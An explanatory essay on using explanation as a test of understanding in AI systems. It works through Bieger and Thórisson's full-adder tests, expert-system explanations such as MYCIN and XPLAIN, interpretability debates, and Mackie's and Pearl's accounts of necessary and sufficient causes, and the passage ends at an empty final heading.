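# Explanation as a Test of Understanding in AI Systems: Necessary and Sufficient Causes versus Printouts of Stored Knowledge

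## What does it mean to test a system's understanding by asking it to explain?

To explain an event is to say what caused it. Teachers ask pupils for explanations to find out whether they have understood a lesson or only memorized the answers, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to test machines in the same way. In *Evaluating Understanding* (2017), Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson proposed tests for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that have to cope with tasks their designers did not foresee. To show that it understands a phenomenon, a system would be asked to predict it, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it. In the explanation test, the system must identify the variables that account for whatever the examiner asks about, "no more and no less", so printing out everything it knows would not pass. The paper proposes these tests but does not try them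 on any system.

### Why good performance is not enough

Researchers mostly evaluate AI by scoring it on a specialised task. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) accepted this method for systems with a narrow job but rejected it for general-purpose ones. A score shows how many answers were right, but not how the system reached them. Memorisation works well in a task that never changes, and knowing which things tend to occur together is often enough for prediction, but neither helps a system much when circumstances change.

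*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air friction, so on one assessment EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. But LOOK-UP fails on any time missing from its table, while EQUATION can still compute an answer.

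A real network has shown a similar gap. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between the bodies. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five left out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when run on a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

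Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that this was not a limit of transformers as such, by changing three things. They gave the network positions as continuous numbers, where Vafa and colleagues had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins, added noise during training so that small errors did not pile up, and shortened the stretch of past positions that the network could use. With a long stretch, the network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century, but with a short one it formed internal representations of Newtonian forces. An ellipse and a force law can both predict where a planet will be next month, so a good prediction doesn't show which of them the network has learned.

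Thórisson and Kremelberg argue in *Do Machines Understand?* (2017) that we can't infer from an agent's performance on a task whether it understands. An agent can complete a task by following a list of instructions that mean nothing to it, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding.

### Phenomena, relations and models

The tests are based on a theory of understanding that Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues published in 2016 in *About Understanding*. Under this theory, an agent understands something to the extent that it has a complete and accurate model of the thing's parts, how they affect one another, and how they connect with everything else.

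Bieger and Thórisson write the world as W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩. V is the set of variables, the things that can change or hold a value. F is the dynamics, the rules that turn one state into the next. S₀ is the starting state, D gives the values each variable may take, and R contains any relations between variables that hold in every state.

A phenomenon, Φ, is any portion of the world that someone chooses to treat as a unit (Φ ⊂ W), such as a process, an event or a machine. It has elements φ₁ … φₙ and relations, some causal and some of other kinds, such as part to whole. Inward-facing relations (Rᵢₙ) connect the elements with each other, and outward-facing relations (Rₒᵤₜ) connect them with other phenomena. A driver who knows exactly what the pedals do, but nothing about the engine, understands the car's outward relations well and its inward relations poorly.

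Thórisson and colleagues define an agent's understanding of a phenomenon Φ by how completely the agent's set of models, M_Φ, covers the elements of Φ and how accurately it represents the relevant ones. Understanding therefore comes in degrees. Perfect understanding would mean capturing all the relations, which Bieger and Thórisson do not expect for the outward relations of anything complex, because there may be extraordinarily many.

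The 2016 paper also defines models by their uses, as information structures with which an agent can explain, predict, plan and re-create. The definition in effect already includes the four tests. This makes the theory tidy, but it also means the tests give someone who doubts the theory no independent reason to accept it.

### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal relations matter most here. If a and b tend to change together, then a may cause b, b may cause a, or some third thing may cause both. Thórisson and Kremelberg point out that an agent needs to know which is true before it can tell whether changing a will affect b.

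A causal model holds that information. It consists of variables, with rules for how each depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The gas connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The knob, gas level and flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat's doneness ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, then the gas level, flame and doneness are all 3.

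An intervention sets a variable from outside and lets the rest of the model respond. For example, forcing the flame to low, written do(Flame = 1), replaces the equation for the flame and leaves the other two unchanged. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the flame does not affect the gas. A cook who pressed the igniter and sees a low flame can infer that little gas is flowing, but a cook who forced the flame down cannot.

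A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in this particular case had something been different. "If the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" is true of the grill. We check it by making the same replacement in the equations while keeping the knob, the gas connection and the meat as they actually were. The equations also depend on some background conditions, such as enough oxygen for the flame.

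### One circuit, four tests

Bieger and Thórisson use a circuit that adds as their running example. Each wire carries either 1 or 0, and components called gates set the value of one wire based on the values of others. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Combining them as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) makes an exclusive-or gate, XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1.

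A half-adder adds two binary digits. Its XOR gate produces the sum digit, and its AND gate produces the carry, the digit that moves to the next column as in addition on paper. A full adder adds three digits, A, B and C, where C is usually the carry from the previous column. It consists of two half-adders and an OR gate. One half-adder adds A and B, the other adds C to the result, and the OR gate combines their carries. If H stands for the sum digit that passes between the half-adders, X for the final sum digit and Y for the final carry, then:

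- H = A XOR B
- X = H XOR C
- Y = (A AND B) OR (H AND C)

The connections between the gates are inward-facing relations of the adder but outward-facing relations of a single XOR gate inside it. Bieger and Thórisson also put delays on the wires so that a system has to reason about time.

To test prediction, the examiner supplies some values at some times and asks for others. For example, the examiner might ask what the outputs will be once the circuit has settled with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. H is 1, so X is 1 XOR 1, which is 0. A AND B is 0, but H AND C is 1, so Y is 1. Y followed by X gives 10, which is binary for two. The examiner can also ask for causes given effects, which Bieger and Thórisson call abduction. If Y is 1 and X is 0, then two of the three inputs were 1, and a good answer lists the three possible pairs, with a level of confidence for each. A system could answer both questions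 from a table with eight rows, one for each combination of inputs, without understanding the wiring. Bieger and Thórisson want examiners to query small pieces of the circuit as well as the whole, partly because a wrong final output does not reveal which piece the system has failed to understand.

In the goal achievement test, all wires start at 0. The system controls A and B, can observe C, and must bring X to 1 before time 10 while keeping one particular internal wire at 0. It has to work backwards from X. For X to become 1, the two inputs of the last XOR gate must differ slightly earlier, and one of them is a delayed copy of C, so the system watches C. If C was 0, it sets exactly one of A and B to 1, timed so that the signal arrives at the right moment. If C was 1, it keeps both at 0. The task may be impossible if the delay is short enough and an opponent controls C, and failing it would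 then not be evidence about the system's understanding.

Suppose again that A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The short explanation for why Y equals 1 is that A and C are both 1.

Another test is re-creation, in which the system has to build something that behaves like the adder using only AND and NOT gates. A system that understands the gates can replace the missing OR gate with NOT (NOT A AND NOT B), which takes one AND gate and three NOT gates. The re-creation can be a model rather than a physical copy, since otherwise nobody could understand the solar system, but it must leave no aspect of the phenomenon unexplained. When the physicist Richard Feynman died, his blackboard still carried a note saying that he did not understand what he could not create.

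Thórisson and colleagues rank four tests of understanding from weakest evidence to strongest: prediction, action, explanation and re-creation. Correlations can support prediction. Acting on a phenomenon takes causal knowledge, though a system may sometimes reach a goal through "hacks" and "back doors". Explaining it requires stating the causal relations themselves, and re-creating it shows whether the system's model is complete. This ranking is plausible for a system that has to work out its answers, but less secure for one that has read other people's explanations, because reciting an explanation may be easier than controlling a circuit. Bieger and Thórisson acknowledge that a system without understanding could pass some of the tests, and they rely on all four together.

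### What the explanation test requires

The system has to identify "the necessary and sufficient variables and their relations" for what the examiner wants explained. Roughly, these are the variables that were each needed for the result and together were enough to produce it. The system must leave out everything else. It must also answer at the level the question calls for, which for a circuit could be half-adders, gates or electronic components, and go deeper if the examiner asks.

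The carry question shows how these demands interact. At the level of arithmetic, "A and C are both 1" is a complete answer. It leaves out B because Y would be 1 whether B was 0 or 1. If the examiner then asks how the gates produced the result, the answer is that the AND gate in the second half-adder received 1 from C and 1 from H, and H was 1 because A was 1 and B was 0. This answer has to include B, because if B had been 1, H would have been 0 and the carry would have come from the other AND gate. A system that had only memorised the sentence about A and C could not give this second answer. Bieger and Thórisson value such moves between levels because they help to show whether the answers come from stored statements or from a compact causal model.

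Their example is a picture of a dog. A list of pixel values is a kind of explanation for the label "dog", but they want the system to mention fur, ears, a nose and four legs, and then they want to ask it why it takes something for an ear.

They add that an explanation should bring out the most salient cause. If input A of an AND gate has been 1 all along, and the output becomes 1 when input B does, they expect the system to name B. Both inputs are necessary for the output, so necessity alone does not favour B. B is the more salient cause because the question is about a change, and A did not change.

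The system need not answer in English or any other natural language. Bieger and Thórisson also accept a specialised language at a lower level of abstraction, and even a demonstration in which the system acts on the circuit to show which variables matter. This keeps the test from measuring eloquence. However, a system may answer in terms of its own models, which people may find hard to read, and an examiner cannot mark an answer that nobody can interpret. Bieger and Thórisson leave that problem to interpretability research.

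The closest thing to a test of the theory came a year before the 2017 paper. Thórisson and colleagues had built a system called AERA, which watched two people conduct a television-style interview for 20 hours and then took part in interviews with humans. It produced 73 utterances with four minor grammatical errors. They concluded that AERA had demonstrated prediction and goal achievement, but had only partly demonstrated explanation. Their evidence for explanation was that AERA stores its knowledge as readable causal models, which together represent everything it can explain. This falls short of the 2017 standard because AERA did not have to select from those models to answer a question.

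In 2017, Bieger and Thórisson wrote that virtually no AI system could explain in this way. Language models can now explain a full adder on request, but they may have learned the explanation from one of the many textbooks that contain it. An examiner can therefore get an explanation easily, but it is harder to work out where it came from.

### Evidence of understanding, or understanding itself

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose similar tests. They grade understanding with what-questions, which call for information; why-questions, which call for an explanation; and what-if questions, which call for counterfactuals. For the adder, these might be "what does an AND gate do?", "why is Y 1?" and "what would Y have been if C had been 0?" (The answer to the last is 0.) But they define understanding as the ability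 to perform such tasks, regardless of the system's internal workings, and point out that nobody inspects a student's brain before marking an exam.

Chen and colleagues call this an ability-based account and contrast it with model-based accounts, which define understanding by what is inside a system. Thórisson's theory is model-based, and he treats a correct explanation as fallible evidence of a good model. The two accounts usually lead to the same conclusion about a system like LOOK-UP, since new cases reveal that it relies on a table. They lead to different conclusions about a system that passes every test anyone can devise but contains nothing like a causal model.

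A high exam mark is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person. As Chen and colleagues note, a high mark on the bar exam is good evidence of legal understanding in a law student because it tends to go with relevant knowledge, experience and ability. A language model can earn the same mark without the experience, and possibly without the ability to generalise. Failure is also hard to interpret. Bieger and Thórisson mention that a system with accurate models may still do badly because it cannot reason from effects to causes, or cannot output more than one possibility.

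### Three kinds of explanation

"Explanation" in AI can refer to a system explaining the world, a system explaining its own decision, or people explaining the system. Bieger and Thórisson separate the machine's understanding from ours by asking who is trying to understand, and what. An AI that accounts for the adder's carry is explaining the world. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) reviews research on autonomous robots, including robots that explain themselves by telling a person why they are carrying out an action. Engineers who trace an output to particular inputs or parts of a network are explaining the system.

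A medical example shows how these can differ. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that when researchers removed the images from benchmark questions, scores dropped steeply on questions from one medical journal, NEJM, but remained stable on questions from another, JAMA. This suggests that models could answer many of the JAMA questions from the text alone. If a model answered one of those questions correctly and cited a shadow on the scan, its explanation could be a true account of the patient's illness but would be a false account of the model's answer if the model would have given the same answer without the scan. The researchers who removed the images were doing the third thing, explaining the system from outside.

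Bieger and Thórisson designed their test for explanations of the world, although their dog example is about a decision, since fur and ears are the system's reasons for choosing a label. Thórisson later turned to systems that explain themselves, whose explanations are harder to grade. An examiner can check an answer about the adder against the wiring diagram, but checking an explanation of a decision requires knowing what happened inside the system that made it.

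## Why is a full printout of what a system knows not an explanation?

Suppose an examiner asks why the adder's carry, Y, is 1 when A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The system prints everything it has stored about the circuit, including the equations for H, X and Y, the behaviour of every gate and the length of every delay. The printout is accurate and contains the answer, but Bieger and Thórisson would still fail the system. They state the rule that a full printout is not an explanation in one sentence, without arguing for it at length, but the adder illustrates the reason for it.

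### The reader does the selecting

The printout contains the causes but doesn't mark A and C as the inputs that mattered, or B as one that made no difference. To find that out, the examiner has to put the values into the equations and check what happens to Y when each input changes, so it is the examiner who explains the carry rather than the system.

The printout would also be the same whatever the question, even if the examiner had asked why X is 0. If two systems store the same statements but only one can work out causes from them, their printouts will be identical, so the examiner cannot use them to tell the systems apart. The short answer "A and C are both 1" is at least some help, because a system that could not select the causes would probably have named something else.

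Storing a statement doesn't show that a system can use it. A text file can hold the equation Y = (A AND B) OR (H AND C), and a system can print the file without being able to compute Y. Similarly, when a student copies out a whole chapter in an exam, the marker can't tell whether the student knows which paragraph answers the question, even if the chapter is correct.

### What MYCIN printed

Developers of expert systems met this problem in the 1970s. These programs give specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts. One of them, MYCIN, was built at Stanford University to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how physicians could question the program. Scott and colleagues reasoned that if the rules adequately showed why the program had acted, it could explain itself by printing those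 rules in English.

When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category. It listed what it had already established about the organism, which was Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Then it printed the rest of Rule 037: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY brought up Rule 003, which used the category to identify the organism. The command HOW showed where an established fact had come from. For the organism's ability to live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027. For the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the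 question.

MYCIN's explanations were already much better than a full printout. The program recorded each consultation as a tree of goals, with the rules it had tried for each goal. The WHY command moved up the tree and the HOW command moved down, so the answers concerned the patient and question at hand. Answers to general questions were less selective. When a user asked how MYCIN decides that an organism is a contaminant, it listed ten rules by number and prompted the user to choose which ones to see.

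William Clancey found a deeper problem when he used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN's rules mentioned neither fact. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay on why this rule was so difficult to understand in April 1975, three months after he joined the project. A full printout of MYCIN would therefore have been too long and still have lacked the cause, and even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

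MYCIN also had no reason for the order in which it tried its rules. It followed their numbers, which reflected when people had entered them. If a physician wanted to know why it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the only true answer was that Rule 535 came before Rule 543.

Clancey then wrote a program that added causes to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. The program related each rule to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and produces symptoms. It also dropped conditions that only controlled when a rule applied, such as a check that the patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism. This left a single condition to explain in the vast majority of rules. For example, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach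 the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

These explanations come close to "no more and no less", but Clancey had supplied the account of infection and decided which conditions were clutter. In his 1993 notes, he called such explanations after-the-fact design rationales. They help people see why someone wrote a rule, but they don't prove that the rule is correct.

### How XPLAIN supplied the missing reasons

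William Swartout ran into the same difficulty with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program explained itself by translating its code into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) gives the program's explanation of how it handled one patient's thyroid condition. The program added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a list of reasons. Three of these four steps were record-keeping, and the explanation never stated outright that the program was going to lower the dose.

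In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. The program could not answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The programmers had used such knowledge to write the program, but they left it out because the program could run without it. Similarly, a cook can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

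Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was a system that wrote the advisor's code and kept a record of how it had done so. It worked from two bodies of knowledge:

- A *domain model* held causal facts. For example, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis can each cause other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which may lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation.
- *Domain principles* held methods. One of them was that if a patient has a condition that causes the same danger as the drug, the program should reduce the dose.

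XPLAIN matched this principle to the facts about potassium and calcium and generated the code to check for each. If a user asked why the advisor requested the patient's potassium level, it stated the causal chain and the resulting reduction in dose. If the user asked the same about calcium, it gave a shorter answer and pointed out the parallel with potassium. It left out the steps that labels in the principles marked as record-keeping.

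The causal facts in XPLAIN were more than stored text because changing them would have changed the program it produced. Swartout (1983) adds that most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug if someone changed the domain model. But people had written both the facts and the principles. XPLAIN showed that a program can give selective, causal explanations if someone provides the causes in a usable form, but not how a system could discover those causes itself.

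### Pixels and weights

A neural network stores numbers, not readable rules that could be printed. Bieger and Thórisson reject a list of pixel values as a reason for the label "dog". Their list begins with [255, 255, 0], the amounts of red, green and blue in pixel (1,1). For a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the list would contain 150,528 numbers. It would describe the lawn behind the dog as thoroughly as the dog, and the network could output the same kind of list to justify the label "cat" for another picture.

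A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Publishing them produces a printout on a far larger scale. Some philosophers nevertheless consider such a printout an explanation. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) discuss a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms by density. We can deduce the classification from the network's weights, its connections and the values of the input image. This fits a classic account by the philosopher Carl Hempel, in which explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. On their view, an explanation is still an explanation when complexity makes it harder to understand. They also think an explanation of why salt dissolved still counts if it includes irrelevant claims about salt under a magic spell, though these make it much worse.

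In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that Hempel's laws had to be general, whereas a list of weights states particular facts about one network. He also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced a given output, because many different settings can make equally accurate predictions. This is a serious problem for someone who sees only the outputs, but a much smaller one for someone who has the weights.

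This dispute is partly over what "explanation" means, but the case against printouts holds whichever side is right. Erasmus and colleagues themselves hold that understanding something takes more than having an explanation of it. If a list of weights is an explanation in their sense, a system can provide one without understanding, so an examiner testing for understanding should not give marks for the list.

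### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines how much a reader gains from a complete description, using the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording simulated it starting up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. This gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, which they analysed with standard methods from neuroscience.

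Researchers disabled one transistor at a time in a microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game. These are parts of simple components, such as full adders, and aren't specialised for any game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

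The other methods gave similarly mixed results. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly related to it. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps predict the future of another. It correctly showed that the registers (small stores of data) affect the accumulator (which holds results), but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

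Jonas and Kording could judge these results because they knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes what is in its registers or interacts with the outside world. This description, which computer science students learn, hardly mentions individual transistors, and none of the analyses produced anything like it.

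Jonas and Kording had a complete description of the chip that they could run and alter at will, but they still had nearly all the explaining left to do. They valued the wiring map because they could not have simulated the chip without it. Their study leaves open whether someone could get from the wiring to an understanding of the chip. They looked only at games starting up, and they thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

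### Why "everything" is always a correct answer

If the network involves no randomness, the pixel list is sufficient for the label, because the same 150,528 numbers will produce "dog" every time. But the full set of inputs to any such system is sufficient for its decision, right or wrong, so this reveals nothing about why the network made this one. For the adder, A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1 are together sufficient for Y = 1, but so are A = 1 and C = 1 without B. Dropping either of those two leaves the carry uncertain, so they form a minimal sufficient set. Researchers have developed algorithms that look for such sets among a network's inputs.

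Requiring an explanation to give necessary as well as sufficient causes does not rule out the full printout if we treat the whole model as a single cause. The output disappears without the network and is unchanged when the whole network is kept, so every network is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method that splits a network's weights into components. Components that add up to the original weights will necessarily behave like the original network when all of them are present, so the method also requires the split to use as few components as possible to reproduce the network's behaviour. A claim about a small part is worth testing because it can be wrong. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) found that less than 0.2% of a language model's parameters could be enough to imitate predictions of the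 next word or word fragment from the current one alone. Removing such a part badly damaged the model's performance.

An explanation can also leave out too much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a complete explanation of a network's behaviour may contain redundant variables, while a minimal one may omit variables that matter only on rare inputs. The risk of omission is smaller when the question is about one event, such as why Y is 1 now, because the answer does not have to cover any other case. This is a reason to judge "no more and no less" against the question rather than against everything the system does.

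### When a printout is good evidence

An examiner who has the whole model can run it, and can find the causes of the adder's carry by making a few substitutions in its equations. This may be enough for some purposes, such as checking whether a dosing program is safe. The model can also be evidence about the system's understanding, since a system that has built an accurate model has done much of what Thórisson's theory means by understanding. Bieger and Thórisson accept this in their discussion of re-creation, where they say examiners would ideally see and interpret the models a system has formed.

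However, running the model leaves the examiner to do the explaining, and the microprocessor study shows how much work that can be. It also matters whether the system uses the printed model. A network certainly uses its weights, because they produce its outputs, but an equation in a file may have no connection to the system's behaviour. Even a model that the system does use may be only a table of answers.

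A short printout is a harder case for the argument. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as a measure of how good an explanation of a network is. The adder shows why brevity can count as evidence. A chain of 32 full adders can add two 32-digit binary numbers, and the same three equations describe each column. A table of every possible sum would need 2⁶⁴ rows, about 18 quintillion, so a system that prints the equations has not simply stored the results. Bieger and Thórisson suggest asking a system for ever more compressed explanations, and think that a system that produced an equation as compact as E = mc² for a *new* phenomenon would truly understand it.

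The phenomenon must be new, because a system can copy a famous equation as easily as a long table. A short explanation can also still be hard to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* acknowledges that its standard measure of complexity assumes unlimited computing power, which makes the measure a poor model of human readers.

Whether a short causal model is a good answer depends on the question. If the examiner asks how the adder works, the three equations are a good answer, even though they are also everything the system has stored. If the examiner asks why Y is 1 this time, the equations don't single out A and C. The reader can do that in seconds here, but has to supply more of the answer when the printout is longer.

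A full printout therefore does not show that a system can pick out the causes of a particular event, but neither does it show that the system can't or that it has no causal model. A selective answer doesn't show this ability either. Swartout describes "canned text", answers that programmers write in advance for the questions they expect. For example, a program designed for adults might tell a physician that an infant is too young for it to treat. The message gives only the relevant fact, but the program handles it like any other string of characters.

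## What makes something a necessary or a sufficient cause?

Bieger and Thórisson want a system to name the variables that are necessary and sufficient for a result, but they don't define "necessary" or "sufficient". Both words come from logic, where they describe what we can infer from what. An explanation has to state what causes what, and inference can run in the opposite direction, from effect to cause.

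### From conditions to causes

In logic, x is a *sufficient condition* for y if y is true whenever x is true. It is a *necessary condition* for y if y is never true without x. So if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. For example, a gas grill has a flame only if someone has connected the gas. The flame is therefore a sufficient condition for the connection, and anyone who sees it can conclude that the gas is connected. But the flame did not cause the connection. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) that if x is a necessary *cause* of y, it does not follow that y is a sufficient cause of x.

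Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, make a similar point about a flagpole. Given the angle of the sun, we can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow, but only the height explains the shadow. Hempel's account of explanation as deduction from laws allows both. Probabilities alone do not supply the missing direction either. A barometer usually falls before rain, so a low reading makes rain more likely, but nobody can stop the rain by pushing the needle up. (Some explanation software uses "sufficiency" and "necessity" for P(y|x) and P(x|y), a classifier's precision and recall, which are also measures of inference.)

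### Mackie's house fire

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) argues that what people call a cause need not be necessary or sufficient for its effect. In the paper's main example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler overhead.

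The short circuit belonged to a set of conditions, along with the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, that was enough for a fire. The rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) uses "non-redundant" instead of "necessary", which is clearer because the factor is needed only within its own set.

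When the adder's inputs are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, A and C form a minimal sufficient set for the carry. The set is not necessary, because A and B, or B and C, would also produce a carry if both were 1. A and C are therefore each an INUS condition of the carry.

In a later book, Mackie described a cause as something "necessary in the circumstances": both events happened, and in the circumstances the second would not have happened without the first. The University of Notre Dame's *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* list three difficulties that he had to face:

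- Two effects of a common cause, like the falling barometer and the rain, can look like cause and effect.
- In cases of overdetermination, where two causes were each enough, neither was necessary.
- The definition does not separate causes from background conditions. The house would not have burned without oxygen, but no fire investigator would report oxygen as the cause.

Mackie addressed the last difficulty by judging causes against a *causal field*, the background we take for granted when we ask a question. His 1965 example was a man with skin cancer. If we ask why he developed it now and not earlier, the field is his own life, and the cause might be his exposure to radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, the exposure is part of the field and cannot be the answer.

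### Pearl's three probabilities

Mackie's definitions give a yes-or-no answer. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced them with numbers calculated from a causal model, intended partly for AI systems that generate explanations.

Let x and y stand for two events happening, and x′ and y′ for their not happening. Let yₓ mean that y would happen if someone brought x about, and y′ₓ′ that y would not happen if someone prevented x. Pearl's definitions are:

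- **Probability of necessity:** PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y). Given that x and y both happened, how likely is it that y would not have happened without x?
- **Probability of sufficiency:** PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′). Given that neither happened, how likely is it that bringing about x would have produced y?
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** PNS = P(yₓ, y′ₓ′). How likely is it that y would happen with x and would not happen without it?

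They are connected by an identity:

PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS

The cases in which y would happen with x but not without it fall into two groups, and each of the two terms measures the size of one group. In the first group, x happened, so y did too, and x was necessary for it. In the second, x did not happen, so neither did y, and x would have been sufficient for it.

Pearl illustrates the definitions with a bet on a fair coin. Suppose you bet on heads and win a dollar. The coin landed heads, so a bet on tails would have lost, and PN is 1. If you had bet on tails and lost, the coin would also have landed heads, so a bet on heads would have won, and PS is 1. But PNS is only ½, because before we know the result, there is an even chance that the coin will land tails and a bet on heads will lose.

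Now suppose a crooked bookie ignores your bet and pays out whenever the coin lands heads. You still win half the time whichever side you choose, so the statistics on bets and wins are the same as before. But your bet no longer affects whether you win, and PN, PS and PNS are all 0. No amount of data on bets and wins, even from a controlled experiment, can distinguish the two games, so a system that has learned only those statistics cannot explain why you won.

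### When data are enough

With two further assumptions, we can calculate all three quantities from data. *Monotonicity* means that x never prevents y in any individual case. (The coin game breaks this assumption, since betting on heads sometimes turns a win into a loss.) *Exogeneity* means that how y would respond to x is independent of whether x happens, so cases with and without x are comparable. Under both assumptions:

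- PNS = P(y|x) − P(y|x′)
- PN = [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x)
- PS = [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / [1 − P(y|x′)]

Pearl applies these formulas to children in southern Utah who were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Leukaemia killed 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. PN, the chance that a highly exposed child who died of leukaemia would have survived without that exposure, is about 37.5%. PS is about 1.6 in 10,000, because radiation caused leukaemia in very few of the exposed children. A lawyer for a bereaved family would care about PN, and an official deciding whether to permit another test would care about PS.

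If cases with and without x are not comparable, monotonicity still gives an answer, provided we know from an experiment what would happen if everyone, or no one, were exposed:

- PNS = P(yₓ) − P(yₓ′)
- PN = [P(y) − P(yₓ′)] / P(x, y)
- PS = [P(yₓ) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′)

Pearl invented a lawsuit to show how much this can matter. A man has died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. Using the trial alone, PN would be 0.125, which suggests the drug was probably not to blame. But among patients who made their own choice, 2 of 1,000 died with the drug and 28 of 1,000 without it. The formula now gives (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1, so the drug certainly killed him. The trial shows that 1.4% of patients would die without the drug. The 28 patients who refused it and died are already 1.4% of the 2,000 who chose for themselves,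 so nobody who took it would have died anyway.

Without monotonicity, data usually give only a range for a probability of causation. In the coin game, PNS could be anything from 0 to ½. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification*, derived the narrowest ranges possible when experimental and observational data are combined. An examiner asking about an adder does not need these ranges, because they can work out the exact answer from the wiring diagram.

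### Why the answer is B

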